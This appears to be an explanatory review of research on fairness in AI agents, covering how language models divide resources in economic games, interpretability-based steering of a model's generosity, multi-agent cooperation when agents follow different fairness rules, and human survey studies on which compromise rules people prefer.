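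People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, up to five for one, and many of its offers would have left it worse off. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted.

A one-for-one trade can be unfair even though it looks fair. Suppose you value red chips at 20 cents and blue ones at 90, while I value red at 60 and blue at 50. If you give me a red chip for a blue one, you gain 70 cents and I gain 10. Neither of us can see the other's gain, so equal numbers are the only kind of equality we can both check. By trading one for one, people therefore used the same sort of shortcut that the models used with wood and stone.

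A group of models loses little when its members make each other generous offers, because what one gives away another receives. A model that made such offers to a tougher opponent would lose out, so Qian and colleagues warn that others could exploit it. They didn't test mixed groups, and both models date from 2024.

GPT-4o's generous offers are not enough to show that it is altruistic. Qian and colleagues suggest that its training on cooperative conversations may have rewarded it for avoiding friction. It may also just have been bad at working out which offers were profitable, and an offer that gives something away by mistake looks the same as one that does so on purpose.

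### Separating preferences from mistakes

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to tell the two apart. They assume that a model's choices reflect a utility function, plus several ways of failing to maximise it. Leaving out a term for environmental effects, the function is

U = m × [(1 − a)x + ay] − e × |x − y|.

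As before, x is the model's own payoff and y the other player's. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the share of concern that goes to the other player. The weight e penalises the gap between the payoffs, and a negative e would mean the model favours gaps. The weight m sets how much payoffs matter compared with the gap and the environment.

The second part of the method turns these values into probabilities. If option 1 is worth v₁ and option 2 is worth v₂, the odds of choosing option 1 are exp(β(v₁ − v₂)) to 1, where β measures how closely choices follow the values. Other parameters represent short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses.

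Suppose a player in a public goods game who contributes 10 tokens loses 5 overall, and the other player gains 8. On the scale that Abels and colleagues use, a purely selfish player values contributing 0.5 less than keeping everything. If these are the only two options, that player would contribute about 12% of the time with a β of 4 and almost never with a β of 20. Someone who counted contributions and ignored β would mistake the selfish player with a β of 4 for a slightly generous one.

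Abels and colleagues tested three recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model answered 15 sets of choices of the kind economists and psychologists give to people, including divisions with varying prices and tasks like the social value orientation slider. Each also played three games with a scripted partner, which involved contributing to a common pot, protecting against a shared loss, and using a resource that can run out. The researchers estimated the weights separately from the choice tasks and from each game.

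With no persona, the estimates for all three models followed the same pattern:

| | Share of concern for the other player (a) | Weight on the gap (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice tasks | about one half | near zero |
| Games | near zero | near zero |

When e is zero, this formula is Charness and Rabin's weighted average, with the same weight whether the decider is ahead or behind. In the choice tasks, the models were therefore close to pure total-maximisers, who are very rare among people, but in the games they were close to purely selfish.

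With the weights from the choice tasks, a model choosing between contracts A, (50, 50), and B, (40, 120), would favour B in either role, because B would be worth 80 and A would be worth 50. With the weights from the games, it would favour A as party 1 and B as party 2. Someone who saw the model only as party 1 in a game could therefore mistake it for an egalitarian. This is an extrapolation, since nobody gave the models these contracts.

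Abels and colleagues used the estimates from the choice tasks to predict behaviour in the final round of each game, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

It isn't clear why. The game prompts disclosed the rule the partner followed, which may have made the partner seem more like a machine than a person. Or the word "game" and a list of payoffs may lead the model to draw on text about winning. The method can't show which explanation is right, because it describes what the choices are consistent with, not how the model arrived at them.

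The formula also can't represent a player who would give up some of its own payoff to lower the other's, whether ahead or behind, because that would require a negative value of a. Such a player could look merely selfish.

Estimates from one game did help to predict choices in the others, however, so some of the models' behaviour carries over between similar situations.

Personas had far larger effects than the models' default tendencies. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas that described what an agent cares about without giving numbers. Those with no concern for the other player produced an average a of 0.05 in the games, and those concerned only with the other player produced 0.93. Telling a model to minimise gaps moved e to 0.98, and telling it to seek them moved e to −0.99. Finer instructions worked less well. A persona meant to have an e of −0.5 averaged −0.27, roughly halfway between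 the target and indifference.

These models followed an instruction about inequality much better than the 2024 models did when dividing goods. But the comparison is weak evidence of progress, because choosing among 11 contribution levels is closer to picking from a list than to searching through thousands of allocations.

### Changing generosity from the inside

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activity instead of changing its input with a persona. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and a dictator game with 100 units of money.

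Under a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people in earlier research. Calling the model "generous" in the prompt raised its average to 49.1%, and calling it "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. The two persona prompts differed only in that word, so any difference in internal activity had to come from the word.

The researchers then looked for that difference inside the model. At each of its 32 layers, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. Zhang and colleagues selected 2,048 features, 0.024% of the total, that distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one across nine wordings.

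They tested whether these features affect giving in two ways:

1. They ran the model on the generous prompt but replaced some of the features with their values from the selfish prompt. One group of 328 features, those most active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. A random set of the same size, drawn from features they had left unclassified, lowered it by 0.6.
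2. They combined the differences into one direction, f, and added a multiple of it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt, so that h became h + αf. A positive α moved giving towards an equal split, and a negative α moved it towards zero.

The same direction worked in other games. In a trust game, where the model decides how much of its money to invest with another player, investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with α at 1 and fell to 2.8% with α at −1. The model's answers to three trick arithmetic questions hardly changed, so the intervention wasn't simply raising every number the model wrote.

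This is good evidence that the features help cause the model's giving, but what they represent is less clear. In an ultimatum game, the positive direction raised both the model's offers and the lowest offer it would accept. Generosity alone is unlikely to make a responder more demanding, so the direction may have more to do with even splits.

It doesn't look like a concern for the total either. Zhang and colleagues varied what each unit given was worth to the recipient, from a quarter of a unit to four units. At four units, a total-maximiser would give everything and an equaliser would give 20 units. At a quarter of a unit, a total-maximiser would give nothing and an equaliser would give 80. The positive direction raised giving in both cases, so it seems to make the model give more regardless of what each unit is worth to the recipient. We can't tell from this whether a steered model would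 choose contract A or contract B.

### Whether a model has a temperament

A moral temperament, in the sense used for people, is a lasting disposition that shows up across situations and that self-interest doesn't explain. Language models easily meet the requirement that the disposition last, because a given version has the same internal parameters every time it runs. Until the company replaces that version, its answers should be distributed much as they are today. This stability results from how software works and doesn't show that the model favours any rule.

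GPT-4o almost never produced equal allocations itself but usually picked them when given options. Three newer models gave the other player's payoff the same weight as their own in one set of tasks and almost none in another. Hosseini and Khanna also found that answers changed with the prompt template and the order in which the goods appeared, though neither should affect a judgement about fairness. When they made the model one of the recipients, some models favoured themselves and others gave up part of their share, whereas people's answers had hardly depended on whether they were a recipient.

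Persona effects are weaker evidence of instability than they seem. Most people could answer as a selfish person would if an experimenter asked them to, and the model's sharp response to the word "selfish" shows that it can play a role too. To learn about its own tendencies, we have to test it without an assigned role, though even a neutral prompt has a wording and format that affect the answer.

People's answers also shift with the setting, as they did in the fruit problem, but individuals can still rank the same relative to one another. The four models from 2024 did not keep the same ranking, because they were all equally unlikely to produce an equal allocation but differed sharply in how likely they were to pick one.

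Self-interest, the last part of the definition, hardly applies to language models. Points have no value to a model unless its instructions or training give them value. A model that maximises party 1's points may simply be following its interpretation of the task, and it would do the same for party 2 if assigned to that side. It is therefore misleading to call this behaviour selfish, or to call a model kind because it is generous by default.

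"Default" describes what these experiments measure better than "temperament" does, as long as it refers to a particular model, prompt, role and answer format. The direction that Zhang and colleagues found is the closest they come to a disposition, because it is internal and affects several games. But it concerns generosity in one small model, and the experimenters could strengthen or reverse it by changing a single number.

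None of these experiments directly tested whether a model consistently favours one rule. Researchers could do this simply by giving a model contracts A and B as party 1, as party 2 and as an outsider, sometimes asking it to choose between them and sometimes asking it to work out an agreement from the parties' options. If the model kept favouring the same rule, even when the wording changed, it would have a stable preference to explain.

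## Designing AI agents that can cooperate under different fairness rules

Two AI agents can each follow a reasonable fairness rule and still fail to reach a deal because their developers picked different rules. Stastny and colleagues named this problem normative disagreement and built it into a game small enough to solve by hand.

In each round, two players choose B or S without seeing each other's choice. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. (The letters stand for Bach and Stravinsky. In the original story, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.)

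| Plan | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always S | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian rule selects B, the egalitarian rule selects S, and the Nash solution selects a fair coin flip between the two, which both players can see. If the players choose B with probability p, they average 2 + 2p and 2 − p, and the product of these is largest when p is one half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects the coin flip, which gives each player three quarters of its best payoff. Flipping two separate coins would be much worse, because the players would choose different plans half the time and average (1.5, 0.75).

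As with contracts A and B, reasonable rules can lead to different choices because there is no mirror-image option. No player gains from a mismatch, so greed can't explain a failure.

### Agents trained together and agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods that were already known to produce cooperation in simpler games.

- **LOLA**, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, has each agent take into account how its own changes will affect what the other agent learns next. Nobody gives it a welfare function.
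- **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** starts from a welfare function that the designer picks. The agent learns a joint plan that maximises this function, and a punishment that keeps the other player's reward as low as possible. During play it calculates how much the other player gains by departing from the plan, and punishes when it detects defection.

For the second method they used two welfare functions. The first was the sum of the players' rewards, and the second was that sum minus a penalty for the gap between their recent rewards. If we measure the gap round by round, (2, 2) scores higher than (4, 1) on the second function when the penalty is more than a third of a point for each point of the gap.

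They compared pairs of agents that had trained together (self-play) with pairs that had trained separately (cross-play). Cross-play is closer to a real negotiation where agents built by two different companies meet for the first time.

Scoring the results was awkward, because any single welfare function would have taken sides in the dispute. They therefore scored each outcome under every welfare function in the experiment and kept the highest score:

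score = the largest value, over all the functions w, of (w(outcome) − w(failure)) / (w(best) − w(failure)).

For example, if the functions are the sum and the smaller payoff, (4, 1) scores 5/5 and (2, 2) scores 2/2, so both count as complete success. A pair that matches on B in half the rounds and misses in the rest averages (2, 0.5) and scores 0.5. The score measures whether the agents cooperated, but not which of them did better.

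Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and in another game with one obvious cooperative outcome. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

Nobody had given the LOLA agents a fairness rule, but some pairs settled on B during training and others on S, so agents from different pairs often failed to match. Two companies could therefore run the same code and end up with incompatible agents.

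The second bargaining game takes place on a grid. Some coins can only be collected by both players together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each remaining coin can only be collected by the player of its colour. Always collecting the shared coins gives the largest total, but under the inequity-averse function, the player who gains less can sometimes take a coin of its own.

When the first player maximised the sum, pairs scored 0.82 if the second player did the same but only 0.12 if the second player was inequity-averse. When the first player was inequity-averse and the second maximised the sum, pairs scored 0.92. This is probably because the first player gains more from the shared coins. An inequity-averse second player takes an extra coin to make the shares equal, and a sum-maximising first player punishes this as cheating. An inequity-averse first player would allow the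 extra coin, but a sum-maximising second player never takes it.

More recently, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reported on a contest that tested language-model agents in five simulated settings, including haggling and collective action by workers. Contestants had to write their agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners, and the five best agents then played one another. Some agents did moderately well in negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

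The contest doesn't show how such agents handle normative disagreement. Its organisers decided in advance which strategies counted as cooperative and scored agents by how many players used those strategies, so they didn't have to compare the players' welfare. In the game with B and S, they would have to decide beforehand whether to count (4, 1), (2, 2) or both as cooperative.

### An agent that switches rules

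Ordinary tit-for-tat has no good response to an honest disagreement about what is fair. In the game with B and S, a tit-for-tat agent doesn't count the mismatch as defection, so it continues with its own plan and both players keep getting nothing. In the grid game, it punishes a partner that is following another impartial rule.

Stastny and colleagues gave the agent a list of acceptable welfare functions to replace the single one. It then works as follows:

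1. The agent picks a function from its list, either at random or in order of preference, and follows the matching plan.
2. If the other player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its own list.
3. If the other player is really defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

The check for disagreement comes before the check for defection, so the agent doesn't punish a partner merely for having another idea of fairness.

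The draw needs to be random. If two agents accept both rules but start with different ones, and each switches to the other's rule, their rules will still differ. With a fair random draw, they match half the time. If they notice each mismatch at once, they lose an average of two of the 20 rounds in a training episode.

In the experiments, agents with lists of acceptable fairness rules failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. Often, only one agent had to be flexible, meaning that it accepted more than one rule. In the grid game, a sum-maximising first player scored 0.69 with a partner that accepted both sum-maximising and inequity-averse functions, compared with 0.12 when the partner was only inequity-averse. Two flexible agents scored 0.91.

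Agents that accept only a short list of fairness rules can still fail to cooperate. If one agent accepts only maximising the sum of the payoffs and the other accepts only maximising the smaller payoff, a shared coin toss is an obvious compromise, but neither agent will consider it because it is on neither list. The designer therefore has to think of every rule in advance.

### Why flexibility invites exploitation

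An agent that accepts both rules will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. Each developer therefore has a reason to submit a shorter list. Ignoring the few rounds lost to switching, the average payoffs in the game with B and S are:

| | Developer 2 lists both rules | Developer 2 lists only the egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 lists both rules** | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
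| **Developer 1 lists only the sum** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

If developer 2 is flexible, developer 1 gets 4 by being stubborn and 3 by being flexible. If developer 1 is flexible, developer 2 gets 2 by being stubborn and 1.5 by being flexible. But if both are stubborn, they get nothing, as when neither driver swerves in Chicken. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other, each stubbornly submits the short list a third of the time, so one pairing in nine fails.

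Agents that keep both rules on their lists but strongly favour different ones also take longer to agree. If each draws its favourite 90% of the time, each pair of draws matches with a probability of only 18%, so they need between five and six pairs of draws on average, compared with two when each rule is equally likely to be drawn.

Stastny and colleagues show that no design removes this trade-off completely. Suppose player 1 has learned the plan with the largest sum and player 2 has learned the egalitarian plan, and both plans are equilibria. Player 1 can't average more than 2 against this opponent, because going along with the egalitarian plan would give it 2, and if insisting on B gave it more, the egalitarian plan would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't average more than 1. For contracts A, (50, 50), and B, (40, 120), the limit is (40, 50), the same outcome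 as under Armstrong's rule.

An agent that reliably exceeds this limit against followers of other rules is no longer playing an equilibrium, so someone can gain by treating it differently. This holds even if the agents can talk. In most clashes between rules, the agents will also end up well below the limit. Stastny and colleagues prove that if each agent punishes any departure from its plan forever, two agents with different rules can get stuck punishing each other, although neither has tried to cheat.

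A designer could make the agent accept a less favourable rule only some of the time, like the random refusals proposed for human bargaining. That would discourage short lists, but it would also bring back some of the failures the list was meant to prevent.

All of this assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards. Tit-for-tat needs them during play to tell whether a departure from the plan was profitable, and a list-using agent needs them to recognise which rule its partner is following. Real negotiators have reasons to hide or misstate what a deal is worth to them. If the rule is the largest total, party 1 can win contract A by claiming that each point matters more than seven times as much to it as to party 2. If the rule is to help whoever gains least, a party can benefit by understating its own gains.

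Full openness about payoffs wouldn't be enough either. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that one agent may consider the Nash solution fair while another prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. On the earlier menu of (0, 144), (30, 120) and (90, 0), the Nash solution gives (45, 90) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives (50, 80). Most people would probably settle such a small difference quickly, but an agent that treats every departure from its plan as cheating might not.

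### Building fairness into what an agent learns

Another approach is to change the rewards agents learn from, so that they start with similar ideas of fairness. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. They subtracted the formula's two penalties from each agent's reward, one for having less than others and one for having more, with each penalty averaged over the other agents. They aimed to improve cooperation in games where actions that benefit an agent now harm the group later.

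Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, change how an agent learns from its rewards without changing the rewards themselves. At each step, a learning agent calculates a gradient, the direction to adjust its internal settings that would raise a given quantity fastest. In their method, the agent calculates one gradient for its own expected reward and another for the group's average. It follows a weighted mixture of the two unless they conflict, in which case it uses the gradient for whichever quantity is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other quantity.

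For example, suppose an agent is doing worse than average, its own gradient is (1, 0), and the group's is (−1, 1). Following its own gradient would hurt the group. The method turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which still raises the agent's own reward and, for a small enough step, leaves the group's unchanged. An agent that is doing better than average follows the group's gradient instead, adjusted so that it doesn't reduce its own reward.

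They tested this in three games. In Unfair Coins, a green and a red agent get 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. Fifteen in every 16 coins are green. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears away waste, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The table shows the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards, where 0 means perfect equality:

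| What each agent learns from | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity-averse reward (2018) | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Kim and Sycara's method | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, agents that learned from the group's reward divided the work very unevenly, with one mostly clearing waste and another taking most of the apples. Kim and Sycara's method spread the rewards far more evenly and kept the average reward about as high. In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents had the most equal rewards but also performed poorly, so a low Gini coefficient can mean that everyone did badly.

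In Unfair Coins, making the rewards equal greatly reduces the total. If each agent takes only its own colour, 16 coins bring the green agent 15 points and the red agent 1. Each green coin that the red agent takes earns it 1 point, but the green agent loses 3: the point it would have earned and a penalty of 2. To make the rewards equal, the red agent has to take 3.5 green coins in every 16 coins. Both then get 4.5 points, and the total falls from 16 to 9. A utilitarian would object to that, so using a method that aims at equal rewards here means choosing one fairness rule over another.

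The guarantee that everyone's rewards become equal assumes that all the agents use this method and that the two gradients keep conflicting. The experiments therefore show what agents can achieve when they share an idea of fairness, but they don't test what happens when one meets an agent with a different idea.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) compares simulated societies of agents that learn norms from one another, and counts a norm as established once more than 90% of agents adopt it. Cooperative norms covered a wider range of circumstances in the societies where agents followed Rawlsian ethics than in the comparison societies.

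Choosing a good norm doesn't ensure that agents will learn it. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) studies agents that help others according to their reputation. Some norms that should have sustained fair cooperation in theory did much worse once agents had to learn by trial and error. A strict norm called stern judging, under which it is good to help those in good standing and to refuse those in bad standing, held up well. Strictness is useful against free riders, but it can easily lead to mutual punishment when two agents sincerely follow different fairness rules.

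### What people want from an agent that serves several of them

A developer might hope to settle the matter by asking people which rule they prefer. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to imagine that a health department was choosing between three proposals affecting three equally large groups. One example concerned savings on the average medical visit:

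| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Participants had to pick the best compromise. Some saw a chart in which the sum appeared as an area, some saw one in which the product appeared as a volume, and others saw both or neither. Where the two rules disagreed, the Nash product was far more popular:

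| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the product, since support for it was highest among those who saw only the chart designed to display the sum. Participants who saw no charts gave less reliable answers. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of them chose it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

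These results also fit a simpler preference for equality. When the only possible outcomes are 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product strictly disagree only when one option gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while the other gives all three groups 51. The second option has the larger product, but it is also perfectly equal and best for the worst-off group. Moore and colleagues found the same trend with outcomes drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101, and report that people preferred the product to rules based on the worst-off or on a penalty for inequality. Those comparisons matter more for the claim that people favour the Nash product in particular.

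The wording may have mattered too, because "compromise" suggests an agreement that everybody can accept. People asked to do the most good with a health budget might favour the largest total more often.

Contract B has the higher Nash product as well as the larger total, so support for the Nash product does not mean support for contract A either. The two rules, maximising the product and maximising the total, often agree in practice. When Moore and colleagues applied them to three existing datasets of moral judgements, the rules disagreed in 15% of cases in one dataset and in about 1% in the other two.

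Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, report five studies in which 2,508 participants had something to gain or lose. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees, with an AI assistant that could help. The other three members were computer programs, though most participants took them for people. Some positions were much more productive than others. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the worst-off members or maximise the total harvest by helping those who were already doing well.

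Some participants knew their position when they chose, and the rest chose without knowing it, behind a veil of ignorance. The odds of choosing to help the worst-off were about nine times as high behind the veil in the first study, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in two larger studies. If 50% of people who knew their position made that choice, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% of people behind the veil did.

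This fits Rawls's prediction better than Harsanyi's, though the result depended on how the rules were described. The veil had no significant effect when the rules were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", with no mention of disadvantaged players. Participants could still see charts of the outcomes, so the wording seems to explain part of the effect.

People who chose behind the veil to help the worst-off also often kept that choice once they knew their position. After the harvest, participants moved to new positions and chose again, this time knowing what those positions were. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain from switching, 66% kept their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their position. People who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose from it mostly switched,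 whether they had first chosen behind the veil (29% kept their choice) or not (33%).

Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works by making people think about fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But people gave their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that choice fair. The veil also had an effect in a study where participants knew the others were programs, which concern for the people affected does not easily explain.

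Both sets of experiments suggest that people often want a shared agent to accept a smaller total so that those who would get little receive more. They don't show that people want the same from an agent that bargains for them alone. People may want the two kinds of agent to behave differently, just as they may want a judge to be impartial but their own lawyer to take their side.

### Who pays for each design

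Contracts A and B make a designer's options easier to compare. Suppose party 1's user thinks the parties should choose equal shares, and party 2's user thinks they should choose the largest total.

| Design | Likely result | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| All developers share one rule | A or B, depending on the rule | The party that the rule disfavours: 70 points for party 2 under A, 10 for party 1 under B |
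| Each agent has a list of acceptable rules | A or B, if the lists overlap | The user whose agent accepts more rules |
| Each agent follows its user's rule | No deal | Both users, who lose at least 40 and 50 points |
| The agents negotiate over the rule | A, B, a lottery or no deal | Both users if talks drag on, and the weaker negotiator if they succeed |

**One shared rule** prevents the worst clashes. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the Nash solution as the shared rule for AI systems that propose divisions to several parties. It also warns that models trained on records of human negotiation will reproduce the power imbalances in those records. Training may not be enough to instil a rule. Stastny and colleagues had to discard some of the agents they trained to maximise the sum because those agents learned the egalitarian outcome instead.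 *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that a separate mechanism should therefore enforce fairness constraints while the system is running.

The developers would still have to agree on the rule, and their interests may differ from their users'. If a company's agents represent party 1 in half of their negotiations and party 2 in the rest, they average 80 points when everyone signs B and 50 when everyone signs A. Such a company is in nearly the same position as Harsanyi's impartial observer and would readily agree to maximise the total. A user who is always party 1 would get 10 points less under B than under A every time, and would never receive the 120 points that go to party 2.

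With a list of rules, the most accommodating party gives up the most, and users may not realise that their agent gives way more often than others do. Qian and colleagues suggest that people may bargain more aggressively when they recognise that a model is yielding. They also suggest that repeated dealings with very demanding agents may weaken people's own habits of fairness. They didn't test either prediction.

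Giving an agent **the user's own rule** respects what each person believes, but users can persuade themselves that the rule that benefits them is fair, as people did in the lawsuit experiment. A user setting up an agent to bargain over wages already knows which side they are on. Leaving the rule unspecified isn't neutral, since language models already tend to favour the largest total in some tasks and their own payoff in others.

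Following a user's fairness rule can lead to a bad outcome even if nobody is hostile or selfish. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier in a situation with both common and opposing interests. Two agents that each stick to their fairness rule and end with payoffs of (0, 0) are therefore in conflict. The paper adds that delegating decisions to AI agents may increase the speed and scale of such failures. A fallback agreed in advance, as in a safe Pareto improvement, would limit the damage.

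Stastny and colleagues suggest **negotiating over the rule** as a topic for future research. Agents might discuss the axioms behind the bargaining solutions, such as whether a new option should ever leave somebody worse off, in the hope that they agree more about principles than about results. But an agent that can work out which outcome each axiom leads to will see that one axiom benefits party 1 and another benefits party 2, and the original dispute may start again.

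Preventing this may require a mediator with some power to decide. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that a mediator that only summarised the discussion wasn't enough to break a deadlock between language-model agents with conflicting requirements. Telling agents to behave fairly also often failed if unfair strategies benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented those strategies. A mediator with the authority to choose between A and B would end the deadlock, but it would need its own fairness rule, and both users would have to accept that rule before they knew which contract the mediator would pick.
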